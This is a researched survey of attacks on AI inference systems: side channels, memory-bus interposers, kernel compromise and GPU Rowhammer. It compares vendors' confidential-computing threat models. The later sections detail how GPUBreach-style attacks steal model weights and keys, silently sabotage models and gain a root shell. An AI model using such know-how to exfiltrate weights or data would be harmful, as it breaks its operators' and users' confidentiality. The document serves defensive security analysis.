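# Side-channel, physical and kernel-level attacks on AI inference systems

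## How an AI inference system is protected, and by which layer

An AI inference system is the software and hardware that runs a trained model on users' requests. Its secrets are the prompts users send, the outputs they get back, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced) and the cryptographic keys that protect the rest. Software provides most of the protection for these secrets. The application encrypts traffic and files, and the operating system prevents programs from accessing each other's memory. Side-channel, physical and kernel-level attacks bypass these protections. A side-channel attack infers a secret from the timing or cache traces of a computation, a physical attack taps the circuits that carry it, and a kernel-level attack reads it from memory with the privileges of the operating system's kernel.

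These attacks have something to find because plaintext has to exist somewhere in the machine during inference. Disk encryption protects stored data and network encryption protects data in transit, but neither protects data while the processor computes on it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, therefore treats full access to inputs, outputs and weights as a basic requirement of inference. Cryptographic methods can compute on data without decrypting it, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which rules them out for interactive use of large models.

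### The path of a prompt

On an ordinary server with no special hardware protection, the serving software loads the model before the first user arrives. It reads the model file from disk, decrypts it if necessary, and copies the weights through host memory (the main memory attached to the CPU) to the GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. If the file is encrypted, its key is in host memory at least while the model loads. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the service runs.

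A prompt then arrives over an encrypted connection. A process on the CPU decrypts it, which leaves both the plaintext and the session key in host memory. The tokenizer splits the text into pieces and replaces each piece with a number from a fixed vocabulary. Tokenization is not encryption, because anyone with the vocabulary can turn the numbers back into text, and developers of open models publish theirs.

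The numbers, still in plaintext, travel to the GPU over PCIe, the link between a CPU and its attached devices. On the GPU, the model combines them with the weights and fills the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for earlier tokens so that the GPU doesn't have to recompute them at each step. The cache derives from the conversation and grows with it, so it needs the same protection as the prompt. Each new token goes back over PCIe to the CPU, which turns it into text, encrypts it and sends it to the user.

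Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, likewise report that on an unprotected machine the prompt, generated tokens, KV cache and weights are all plaintext in host memory and on the interconnect. They say that the hypervisor, the host operating system, another tenant or a person with physical access could read this data, given enough privilege. Encrypted connections and disks protect the data on the network and in storage, but not in host memory or on the interconnect.

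### The layers underneath the application

The program that handles the prompt is the top layer. Below it is the kernel, which runs in ring 0 and maintains the page tables, the records that determine which memory each process can access. On a cloud machine, the customer's kernel runs inside a virtual machine, and the hypervisor beneath it decides which physical memory that virtual machine gets. Firmware starts the hardware before any operating system loads. Many servers also have a baseboard management controller, a small second computer with its own network interface. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says a technician can use this controller to update firmware, control the power, and work on the main machine as if sitting at its keyboard. The chip is the bottom layer and executes everything above it.

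*A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body under the Linux Foundation, gives the general principle: "Security is only as strong as the layers below it." A narrower version, more useful for judging a particular defence, is that a layer cannot protect a secret from the layer that enforces its protection. The kernel's page tables keep a process's memory private, so whoever controls the kernel can change the tables and remove that protection. Likewise, a virtual machine cannot protect its memory from whoever controls an ordinary hypervisor beneath it.

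Encrypting model files protects the weights from someone who copies the disk. To serve the model, however, the application must load both the key and the decrypted weights into memory, where the kernel can read them. Fetching the key from a remote key service at start-up changes when it arrives, but it still ends up in memory the kernel can read.

Debugger blocking also depends on the kernel. A debugger can pause another process and read its memory. Darkbloom, a service that sends prompts to privately owned Macs, has the operating system block debugger attachment and memory inspection so that the owner cannot look at a running request. This is a real obstacle to an owner who has only the usual administrative tools. But the kernel enforces the block, so the block is reliable only if the kernel has not been compromised. Darkbloom therefore also checks the operating system and uses keys bound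 to Apple's secure hardware. An attacker who gets code into the kernel can read the memory without a debugger. Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the equivalent point about servers, where one kernel module can disable or bypass the process isolation that another provides.

Erasing buffers, or overwriting a prompt in memory once the work on it is finished, shortens the exposure. This helps against an attacker who gains access later, for instance through a crash dump or a memory module removed from the machine. It does not stop an attacker who already has access, because the prompt must be in memory while the model works on it. A hostile kernel can copy the prompt then, or suspend the process before the erasing code runs. The application also cannot erase copies outside its reach, such as those in the kernel's network buffers.

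### What the attacker needs

ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, sorts attackers by their access in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): another tenant on the same host, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the manufacturer or its suppliers. The first three correspond to three classes of attack.

An attacker can run code on the same machine as the victim, either as an ordinary program or in a rented virtual machine. This code has no right to read the victim's memory, so it measures side effects in the hardware they share. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives a simple example from elliptic-curve cryptography. A routine works through a secret number bit by bit, performing one doubling for each 0 and a doubling plus an addition for each 1. Because ones take longer, an attacker can work out the ratio of ones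 to zeros from the total running time, which narrows the search for the number. Someone who can also measure the chip's power use can see each step separately and recover the whole number. The programmer can close this leak by adding a dummy addition for every 0. Leaks through speculative execution are harder to see in the source code because they come from instructions that the processor ran early and then discarded.

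An attacker with *ring-0 control* runs code in the kernel or in a layer beneath it. They may have exploited a bug, stolen an administrator's account, or owned the machine from the start. They read secrets directly instead of inferring them. On an ordinary server they can also read GPU memory, because the driver that manages the GPU runs in the kernel.

An attacker with physical access can put an interposer under a memory module, clip an analyser onto the PCIe link, or remove memory chips while they still hold data. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that PCIe analysers are common in the industry, where engineers use them to debug new chips. The Confidential Computing Consortium classes bus monitoring and the extraction of chilled memory as basic physical attacks, and scraping chips open or probing them with an electron microscope as sophisticated ones.

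| Attacker | Access | Secrets exposed on an ordinary server |
|---|---|---|
| Co-tenant, or any unprivileged program | Runs code on the same machine and measures shared hardware | Whatever leaks through timing, cache state or speculation: keys, pieces of prompts and outputs, clues to the model |
| Rogue administrator, or intruder in the kernel or below | Ring 0, hypervisor or firmware | Prompts, outputs and keys in host memory; weights during loading; GPU memory through the driver |
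| Person at the machine | Memory modules, memory bus, PCIe link | Prompts, outputs, keys and weights as they cross the bus or sit in the modules |

One person can belong in more than one row. The owner of a Mac that serves other people's prompts has physical access to the hardware and may also get into its kernel. An administrator who is blocked from reading data directly can try side channels instead. Traffic analysis is a different problem because software can pad or delay packets, whose size and timing an eavesdropper uses to guess the content of encrypted responses.

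### Moving the protection into the chip

If the kernel and the hypervisor are the weak points, one answer is a trusted execution environment, which moves enforcement from them to the chip. The host's kernel still starts the protected workload, gives it processor time and assigns it memory, but the chip controls who can read that memory. ANSSI describes a cycle in which the processor reads data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to the workload, computes on it in isolation, and encrypts the result on its way back to memory. The key stays in the hardware, where no software on the machine can access it.

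Intel SGX, the older design, protects part of a single application. Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and Arm CCA protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential VM, and give each one its own temporary key. AI operators have good reason to prefer confidential VMs, which run existing software without a rewrite. *OTRO* (2026), a paper on protecting the tokenization path, points out that they can also hold terabytes of memory, whereas an SGX enclave is limited in size.

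A confidential VM by itself protects only the CPU and its memory, but the model runs on the GPU, so NVIDIA added a confidential mode to its data-centre GPUs, beginning with the Hopper generation (the H100) and continuing with Blackwell. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the two sides connect. The GPU driver inside the confidential VM and the firmware on the GPU use a key exchange to establish a session key without revealing it to the host. The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts the data and copies it to a shared area called a bounce buffer, from which the GPU fetches it and decrypts it internally. Each transfer uses a fresh initialization vector, a value mixed into the encryption so that the same data produces different ciphertext every time, and an authentication tag that exposes tampering. Both ends also count messages, so an old message fails to decrypt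 if it is sent again. The encryption of the CPU's main memory is weaker in some of these respects, which physical attackers exploit. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. Of the two generations, only Blackwell encrypts that traffic.

Sources disagree on whether data is encrypted inside GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid describe weights and data as encrypted there as well. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on preventing model theft, reports that on both Hopper and Blackwell the hardware restricts who may read the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, but the weights are stored there as plaintext because encrypting every access would be too slow. *CloakLM*'s account is more credible. Asad and Grunseid measured performance and explicitly assumed the security guarantee, while *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), which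 examined the H100's confidential mode component by component, also found that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory at runtime. High-bandwidth memory shares a package with the GPU, so an attacker would have to open the package to tap the memory, at high risk of destroying it. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's video memory is external to the GPU, and NVIDIA's release notes specify that traffic between the two is encrypted.

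With both protections on, the prompt is plaintext inside the confidential VM, where the CPU decrypts and tokenizes it, and again inside the GPU package. It is ciphertext on the memory bus and on PCIe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketch a stricter arrangement in which only the accelerator holds the key and the CPU forwards data it cannot read, but that would not suit a server that tokenizes on the CPU. *OTRO* reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are among the providers building production services that combine CPU and GPU protection.

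A remote customer cannot see whether these protections are switched on. A dishonest host could run the same software on an unprotected machine and read everything. Attestation is meant to let the customer rule this out. The chip computes a hash of the code at launch, adds the processor model, firmware version and security settings, and signs the report with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. NVIDIA fuses a private signing key into its GPUs during manufacture, and its verification service checks the GPU's report and the CPU's against a list of known-good values. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) includes remote attestation in its definition, so a confidential VM without it does not count as confidential computing.

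Attestation also protects the key to an encrypted model file. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the model arrives encrypted and a key service outside the machine releases the decryption key only after checking the attestation report. The key goes straight into protected memory, so the host's kernel never has it. The report covers only what the chip measured. ANSSI warns that memory pages added after launch do not appear in the report, and that cloud providers often supply a confidential VM's initial firmware without letting customers inspect it.

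The rule about layers still applies to the chip, which now enforces the protection. The customer therefore has to trust the chip's maker, as the Swiss NCSC's *Technology brief* acknowledges. The customer's own kernel also remains a weak point, because it runs inside the confidential VM and can read the whole prompt. Gu and colleagues stress that this VM holds all sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has the privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who breaks into the VM defeats the GPU's protection too.

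Encrypting memory does not remove side channels. The host still schedules the confidential VM and can interrupt it after every instruction to watch for patterns, and ANSSI notes that chip vendors do not claim to have mitigated several such attacks. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls trusted execution environments the only pragmatic way to protect inference today. ANSSI recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer of defence, but judges them not secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. It advises customers who fear their own cloud provider to change provider or to run on dedicated hardware in a building they control.

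## What published threat models cover and exclude

A company that sells private inference has to decide which of these attacks its product should withstand, and customers learn its decision from its published threat model, if there is one. The company can handle an attack in three ways. It can exclude the attack, so that a successful one breaks no promise. It can name the attack as a residual risk, conceding that it might work even if the system does everything else the company claims. Or it can leave the attack unmentioned, in which case readers cannot tell whether the company overlooked it, judged it harmless or dealt with it privately.

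Some risk remains for the customer in all three cases, but a customer who knows about it can act, for example by keeping the most sensitive prompts off the service. Exclusion also affects which reported flaws get fixed, because vendors consult their threat models when they decide.

### Exclusions by the chipmakers

Most confidential VMs run on Intel or AMD processors, so the exclusions in those companies' threat models also limit the services built on top. In autumn 2025 researchers published three attacks, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that use an interposer to get at encrypted memory. Intel responded to the first two by saying that such attacks are outside what its memory encryption protects against, and that it had said so originally. In its announcement about the third, *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel keeps the same position. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*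 quotes a fuller statement from Intel that the encryption gives limited confidentiality against people with physical access, and no integrity or anti-replay (freshness) protection. Intel therefore does not claim that the encryption would stop someone with an interposer from altering data or restoring an old version.

AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope for SEV-SNP. *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD's response to TEE.fail, says the company plans no mitigations for this reason. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* gives the same answer to researchers who used access to the motherboard to make two addresses point to the same memory.

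Vendors sometimes fix attacks that their threat models exclude. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that could let an intruder run code on the AMD Security Processor, the small processor that manages confidential VMs. The attack needs physical access, so AMD places it outside the threat model, but the company still released fixes for several lines of server chips, starting in December 2025. AMD probably treats this attack differently from those on memory encryption because it can update firmware in machines it has already sold but cannot change how their hardware encrypts memory.

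Intel and AMD also decline responsibility for many side channels. In 2026 researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google presented TDXRay, techniques that let a malicious cloud host trace a confidential VM's memory accesses and infer sensitive data from them. Intel replies in its *TDXRay* (2026) that software inside the VM can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD reviewed the paper for its own products and, in AMD's *TDXRay*, calls the techniques known, documented and out of scope. It recommends constant-time code, whose running time does not depend on the secret. AMD gave much the same answer to two other papers, in its *SNPeek* and *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, although it has added features to its Zen 5 processors that address some of these leaks.

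A bulletin from AMD (2026) assigns a vulnerability number and a severity score to a firmware bug that could let a malicious hypervisor place a migrated virtual machine on the wrong processor socket. The company therefore accepts responsibility when a malicious hypervisor exploits a bug in AMD's firmware, but not when the hypervisor monitors the cache.

These exclusions extend to the GPU, and choosing a better GPU does not fix the problem. SecurityWeek quotes the TEE.fail researchers as saying that NVIDIA's confidential mode relies on the confidential VM as its trust anchor, so their attack on the CPU's memory also breaks GPU attestation.

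### Services in data centres

The AI company Cohere's *Security Model* describes Model Vault Encrypted, a service in which Cohere runs models inside confidential VMs with NVIDIA GPUs. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* is part of a reference architecture, or template design, for organisations that run another company's proprietary model on confidential VMs they host themselves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out design principles and do not describe a live service.

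Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2024, introduced the servers, built on Apple's own chips, that process requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the service's extension to Google's data centres, where it runs on Intel processors with TDX and on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple announced the expansion on 8 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026).

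| Document and date | Attackers covered | Side channels | Physical access | Kernel compromise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere, undated, as of August 2026 | Hostile host or hypervisor; insiders at Cohere or the cloud provider; network attackers | Named as residual | "Deep" physical access named as residual | Host kernel covered; software inside the VM trusted |
| NVIDIA, undated, as of June 2026 | Host administrators and others with privileged access to the infrastructure | Excluded | Excluded | Host kernel covered; malicious or vulnerable software inside the VM excluded |
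| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, June 2025 | Anyone who controls everything outside the TEE | A "systemic" risk, possibly out of scope | A "systemic" risk, possibly out of scope | Host kernel covered; hypervisor flaws a "systemic" risk |
| Apple, own chips, June 2024 | Apple's staff; network attackers; skilled attackers with physical access | Unmentioned | Covered | Covered by allowing only signed code and no remote shell |
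| Apple, Google Cloud, June 2026 | As in 2024, plus privileged access outside the confidential VM | Covered, with measures beyond confidential computing | Supply-chain tampering covered | Host and guest kernels both open to inspection |
| AMD, SEV-SNP advisories, 2025–26 | Host kernel and hypervisor | Excluded | Excluded, with occasional fixes | Covered where the attacker exploits a firmware flaw |
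| Intel, announcements, 2025–26 | Host kernel and hypervisor | Left to software inside the VM | Excluded | Covered by the design of TDX |

All of these threat models cover a hostile host kernel, but they cover less of the risk from software inside the confidential VM. NVIDIA excludes malicious system images from the model's provider, vulnerable inference code, applications that log the prompts they receive, and compromised administrators of the attestation or key service. Cohere asks customers to trust the VM image and the programs in it, but publishes the source code and a reproducible build so outsiders can check that the running program matches the code. Some firmware from the chipmaker and the cloud provider remains closed-source. Cohere acknowledges that attestation can show that this firmware is genuine and of a known version, but cannot make it auditable.

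Cohere's statement on physical attacks gives power analysis, electromagnetic analysis and invasive chip probing as examples of "deep physical access". An attack that places an interposer under a memory module requires none of these and is cheaper. eSecurity Planet puts the equipment at under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap. The statement does not make clear whether Cohere counts such attacks as a residual risk or has left them out. The risk remains either way, because Intel and AMD exclude these attacks from the threat models for the hardware that Cohere relies on.

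Responsibility for side channels is similarly unclear. Intel and AMD tell developers to write software that does not leak. Cohere describes side channels as attacks on the TEE hardware and as an active area of research. Customers of Cohere's Model Vault Encrypted cannot rewrite the inference server or its tokenizer, so if Intel and AMD are right that the fix belongs in software, Cohere has to make it, and it does not say whether it has.

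Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume a more powerful attacker than the other documents do, one who completely controls every machine, network and storage system outside the TEE. They class CPU side channels, cold-boot attacks (reading data that lingers in memory chips after a shutdown) and hypervisor flaws as "systemic" risks, which a builder inherits from the components. They say that some of these risks, but not all, may be out of scope, without specifying which. That is defensible in a paper on design principles, since each builder has to decide which risks to exclude. If a company copied the wording into its own threat model, its customers would not know which risks it had excluded.

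The same paper also cites a stricter standard from the research organisation RAND, whose 2024 report on securing model weights defines five security levels. RAND asks for TEEs with protection against physical attacks at the top two levels, which are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. AMD and Intel say that SEV-SNP and TDX do not provide this protection. An AI developer aiming for those levels would have to add physical protection or use different hardware.

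Apple's 2024 threat model includes an attacker who has physical access to a server and enough skill to defeat some of its hardware security. Apple says that its checks on the hardware supply chain would make large-scale attacks prohibitively expensive and likely to be discovered, and that an attacker who compromised a few machines could not direct a chosen person's requests to them. It bases the second claim on what it calls target diffusion, in which the user's device removes identifying details from the routing information, sends the request through another company's relay, and encrypts it for only a small group of servers. Apple does not claim that a physical attack on a single machine would fail. Trail of Bits' *PCC*, a commentary by a security firm from June 2024, praised Apple for including physical attackers, whom threat models for machine learning sometimes overlook.

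Apple's 2024 overview does not mention side channels, although Trail of Bits pointed out that GPUs and secure enclaves had leaked data before. Trail of Bits researchers had found LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program on a GPU read another's language-model output, and some Apple chips were still vulnerable. By 2026 Apple was addressing side channels directly. It said that on Google Cloud it does not rely solely on confidential computing to stop attackers with privileged access outside the VM. It opens both the host's and the VM's software to outside inspection and allows privileged access to neither. If nobody can run unapproved code on the host, an attacker cannot run a side-channel tool there. Cohere, by contrast, treats the host as hostile without adding these controls. Apple also said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over the summer of 2026, so its June announcement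 partly described unfinished work.

These documents cannot show whether a company has unpublished controls. A company might guard its server rooms closely and still exclude physical attacks, because it does not want to promise that the guards will succeed. Different documents from the same company may also cover different risks. Apple's 2024 overview has little information about who protects the buildings, but an audit report from Apple (2026) names three data-centre companies that provide physical security for the service. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* refers readers to a separate security guide for attack scenarios and offers rewards to people who find flaws. It lists "physical or internal access" among the most critical threats, but its list of rewards has entries for remote attacks and privileged network positions and none specifically for physical attacks. A company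 may therefore defend against an attack that its documents don't mention, but the customer has no commitment to hold it to.

### Services on strangers' Macs

Umbra, like Darkbloom, sends prompts to privately owned Macs, where the model runs as an ordinary macOS process. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate processor for cryptographic keys, helps prove the machine's identity but does not run the model. Because the owner controls the machine, these services are harder to secure than a service in a guarded data centre.

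Umbra's *Threat model*, version 0.4 as of June 2026, assumes that the machine's owner is hostile, has root (full administrator rights) and has physical possession of the machine. The models are public, so the data to protect are the user's prompt and the output. Umbra blocks debuggers and memory readers, runs the model inside its own process so that there is no local traffic to intercept, and erases its buffers after each request. It also rechecks the machine every five minutes. These defences are mostly software-level, so they depend on the kernel.

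Umbra's threat model excludes unpatched vulnerabilities in the kernel or the Secure Enclave, a compromise of the authority that signs Apple's attestations, and destructive probing of the memory chips. Umbra lists these under the heading "Residual Risk" but describes them as assumptions that the model excludes. The description is the accurate one, because the security promise holds only if none of these things happens. "Unpatched" could mean either that Apple has not yet fixed a flaw or that the owner has chosen not to install the fix. The threat model does not mention side channels or non-destructive physical attacks.

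Umbra's protections also depend on the level of trust the user requests. The "standard" level includes only controls on the model catalogue and the provider's account. The next level adds hardware checks, and only the highest includes proof that the Mac is running the audited program. A user who accepts the standard level therefore has little technical protection against the hostile owner in Umbra's threat model.

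In July 2026, Darkbloom concluded on its privacy page that a machine's owner could not read prompts through any software route, but it had withdrawn that conclusion by 23 November. Both versions of the page describe a provider process that refuses debuggers and rely on System Integrity Protection (SIP), a macOS feature that stops even an administrator from altering protected parts of the system.

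| Subject | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Mac's owner | Cannot read prompts through software, the operating system or debugging tools | Not "cryptographically unable to read the process" |
| Remaining attacks | Only physical probing of the memory chips | Reading memory with SIP off; physical probing unmentioned |
| Encryption | "End-to-end" | Not end-to-end between user and provider |
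| Coordinator, the server that routes requests | Confidential VM with AMD SEV-SNP | Confidential VM with AMD SEV; decrypts each request, so users have to trust it |
| Verification by users | Every aspect independently verifiable | Attestation results public, but not Apple's raw certificates or receipts |

The defences on the two pages are nearly the same, so the revision looks more like a correction of the claims than a report of weaker protection. The July claim that physical probing was the only attack left was wrong given Darkbloom's own design. Darkbloom argued that an owner could not weaken the protection while a request was running, because turning SIP off requires a restart, which ends the provider process. That argument does not cover an owner who restarts with SIP off and then gets past the attestation checks, or an exploit that takes over the kernel while SIP is on. Researchers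 have demonstrated a kernel exploit on Apple's M5 chip.

Darkbloom's remaining risk isn't comparable to the one Apple accepts for Private Cloud Compute, although Darkbloom's July page likened the two. The likely attacker on Darkbloom already has the machine at home, while Apple keeps its servers in controlled data centres, includes physical attackers in its threat model and makes it hard to steer a particular user's request to a particular machine.

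The November page is more candid about the owner and about encryption, but it no longer mentions physical probing, which the earlier page named as a risk. Nothing on the page suggests that Darkbloom has found a defence against it. The page also says "SEV" where the earlier one said "SEV-SNP". Darkbloom may simply be using the name of the product family, but SEV is also the name of the oldest version of AMD's technology. Darkbloom still claims that the host cannot read the coordinator's memory. If it means the oldest version, that claim is more than AMD promises, because AMD says that a fully malicious hypervisor is outside the threat model even of SEV-ES, the version that followed.

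### Promises against "the operator"

Most of these services promise to keep data from the operator but exclude side-channel measurement from the host and physical tampering with the server, the attacks the operator is best placed to carry out. Intel and AMD both put physical attacks out of scope. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against. This is wrong about what the two companies promised, but much more convincing about why people buy the technology, since a customer who trusted the operator completely would have little need for it.

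Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote a more modest aim from the Confidential Computing Consortium, which is to make access by a platform's owner or operator no longer "an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, excluding an attack does little harm if the attack costs more than the data is worth. An attack may well cost more than one person's everyday prompts are worth, but it is less likely to cost more than a valuable model's weights are worth when the equipment costs $1,000 or less.

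NVIDIA's reference architecture covers the case where a model company sends its weights to a customer's data centre and wants to hide them from the people who run the machines. NVIDIA promises that those people should not see the weights "through normal platform control". That qualification makes the promise consistent with the architecture's exclusions. The architecture protects the weights from an administrator who is curious, careless or working with ordinary tools, but not from an organisation that decides to steal the model and has the servers in its own racks.

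Cohere makes a stronger claim, that neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read prompts, but qualifies it further down the same page. A Cohere employee without control of the host or access to the building can't easily use the attacks that Cohere names as residual. The cloud provider has both, so the claim covers the provider reading memory directly but not side-channel measurement or physical attack.

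Apple's threat model includes physical attacks, but its promise has a weak point in attestation. Trail of Bits observed in 2024 that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys for its own servers, so a user who fears Apple has to rely partly on evidence that Apple signs. Apple addresses this with a public log of the software it runs and an outside observer who monitors the checks on new hardware. On Google Cloud, it also bases attestation for the most sensitive components on at least two independent vendors, which makes it harder for any one company to deceive the user.

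The security promise is weakest on other people's Macs. Umbra assumes a hostile owner with root and physical custody, but it excludes kernel exploits, the obvious next step for that owner, who can try them in private for as long as they like. Umbra therefore protects only against owners who have administrator tools but no working kernel exploit. That probably describes most owners, so the protection is useful, but a user who reads only Umbra's opening assumption would expect more.

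## Experiments on compromise of the kernel, firmware and hypervisor

Umbra's threat model excludes kernel exploits, which can expose nearly everything an inference service is meant to protect on a machine without a TEE. An attacker in ring 0 can map the inference server's memory into their own program and read the prompts, outputs and keys while the server runs normally. If the keys include the service's long-term private key, the attacker can copy it and impersonate the service until the operator replaces it, even after losing access to the machine.

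An attacker who controls the GPU's kernel-mode driver can read the weights and the KV cache directly from GPU memory. The driver allocates this memory, submits commands, and sets up the GPU's own page tables, which stop one process from reading another's data. The attacker can change those tables. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) explain in *GPUBreach* that GPUs have no privilege rings like those of a CPU, so they call a program privileged if it can do what the driver can do.

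Ring 0 access also lets an attacker switch off the checks that software-level defences rely on. Linux, for example, records each process's user ID in kernel memory, and changing it to zero gives an ordinary program administrator rights. An attacker can turn off debugger blocking in the same way. An application can test its surroundings, for instance by looking for an attached debugger, but the attacker can falsify the result because it comes from the kernel. Monitoring tools that collect their data through the kernel have the same weakness.

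These are normal powers of a kernel, so they don't need experimental proof. It is still unclear how hard it is for an outsider to gain them. Researchers have demonstrated three ways to do so: through a bug in the kernel's own code, through a fault in memory chips, and, on machines with a TEE, through firmware that runs before the operating system.

### A software flaw in macOS

In 2026 researchers demonstrated a macOS kernel exploit on Apple's M5 chip. They reportedly built it within a week, with help from Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. Apple can fix such a bug with an update. Until a Mac has the update, a service that runs its model as an ordinary macOS process has no layer below the kernel to protect it if the kernel is compromised.

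Hardware checks such as secure boot and signed attestations give limited protection against kernel exploits because they mostly describe the system that started up. An exploit that takes over the kernel afterwards can leave those details unchanged, so the Mac would still report Apple's genuine operating system with System Integrity Protection on. Repeating the check every few minutes, as Umbra does, doesn't help if it returns the same start-up facts each time. The checks become useful once Apple has released a fix, because the service can refuse Macs that report an older version of macOS.

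Excluding unpatched kernel flaws from a threat model is reasonable while exploits are scarce and expensive. The exclusion is harder to justify if an exploit can be developed in a week with an AI model, although one success by security researchers is weak evidence of what a typical Mac owner could do. Designers of such services should probably assume that some machines' kernels will be compromised, and limit how many prompts any one machine receives.

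### Rowhammer and the GPU

Attackers can compromise a system through its memory chips without starting from a software bug. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a capacitor and arranges the capacitors in rows. To read any bit, the chip must activate the whole row. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates the same rows so often and so quickly that charge leaks from a neighbouring row and some of its bits flip. The program never accesses the neighbouring row, so the usual permission checks do not stop it. The problem gets worse as memory cells shrink. Manufacturers have built defences into the chips, but researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that bypass them.

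Most of this research concerned CPU memory until Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that cloud providers also rent out. They had to work out how the card assigns addresses to physical rows, and to hammer fast enough despite its slow memory access and frequent refreshes. They then used the flips to corrupt neural networks' weights, which significantly reduced accuracy. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) notes that this evidence was limited to one GPU, with eight flips across four banks of memory. GPUHammer also only damaged models and did not let the attacker read any data.

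GPUBreach, from the same university, uses bit flips on the same type of card to take over the whole machine. The attacker starts with permission to run ordinary programs on the GPU but no administrator rights. The attack targets the GPU's page tables, which the driver stores in GPU memory. Each entry gives the number of a physical page. If a flip changes the number in one of the attacker's own entries, the attacker's program can read and write a page that the driver never assigned to it. If that page contains page-table entries, the attacker can rewrite them to reach any address in GPU memory.

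Most of the work was getting a page table to a place in memory where a flip would hit it. The driver keeps page tables in 2 MB blocks, and the first block is far from users' data. The driver takes another block, from the same memory pool as the data, only when the current one is full. Filling a block in the obvious way would take about 256 GB of allocations, far more than the A6000's 48 GB, but Lin and colleagues found a way to do it with 1 GB. To detect when the driver created a new block, they kept the GPU's memory almost full and timed their own allocations. An allocation that also triggered a new block pushed other data out to the CPU's memory and took noticeably longer. This timing difference is a side channel, which the attackers used to prepare the attack rather than to steal data.

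Hammering six memory banks produced 34 bit flips, nine of them in usable positions. Preparation took about three hours for each usable flip. After that, taking control of GPU memory took 17 seconds on average.

They demonstrated three uses that matter for an inference service:

- They copied model weights from the GPU memory of a running language-model server.
- They recovered private keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, which keeps a key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. They succeeded in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges.
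- They changed a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, the NVIDIA library that does much of the arithmetic for neural networks. The accuracy of five image-recognition models fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%.

The last attack is harder to notice than GPUHammer's because an operator who checks the weights for tampering would find them intact.

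### From the GPU to the kernel

At this point the attacker controls the GPU's memory but not yet the kernel. A GPU can read and write the CPU's memory directly. An IOMMU, a hardware unit between devices and main memory, limits which parts each device can reach. Without it, an attacker can edit the GPU's page tables to point at any address in the CPU's memory. Two other attacks published in spring 2026, GDDRHammer and GeForge, do this. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026), they work only with the IOMMU disabled, which is the default in BIOS settings.

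GPUBreach works with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU has to let the GPU write to the buffers that the driver and the GPU use to exchange messages. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver uses values from these buffers without checking them. They falsified the length of a message, which made the driver copy more data than it had room for and overwrite its own pointers. That let them write four bytes at any address in the kernel's memory, which was enough to change their program's user ID to zero and open a root shell. They assumed that the attacker had already used a separate side channel to find where the kernel keeps its data. The GPU needs a reset afterwards, which an alert operator might notice.

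GeForge and GDDRHammer add evidence that the problem extends beyond one card. GeForge flips bits in the page directory, the level above the page tables. Tom's Hardware reports 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060 and 202 on an RTX A6000, many more than GPUHammer produced. It also reports that most of the 25 GPUs tested with GDDR6 memory were vulnerable. Cards with the newer GDDR6X and GDDR7 memory resisted the attacks.

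The main obstacle to GPUBreach is error-correcting memory (ECC), which stores extra bits so that the hardware can detect and repair small errors. The published attack requires ECC to be off. On GPUs with GDDR memory, turning it on reduces usable memory by about 6% and speed by up to 10%, and Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 GPUs with ECC off by default. They do not regard ECC as a complete defence. On CPUs, researchers have produced three or more errors at once, which can defeat codes designed to detect two. Lin and colleagues leave testing this on GPUs to future work.

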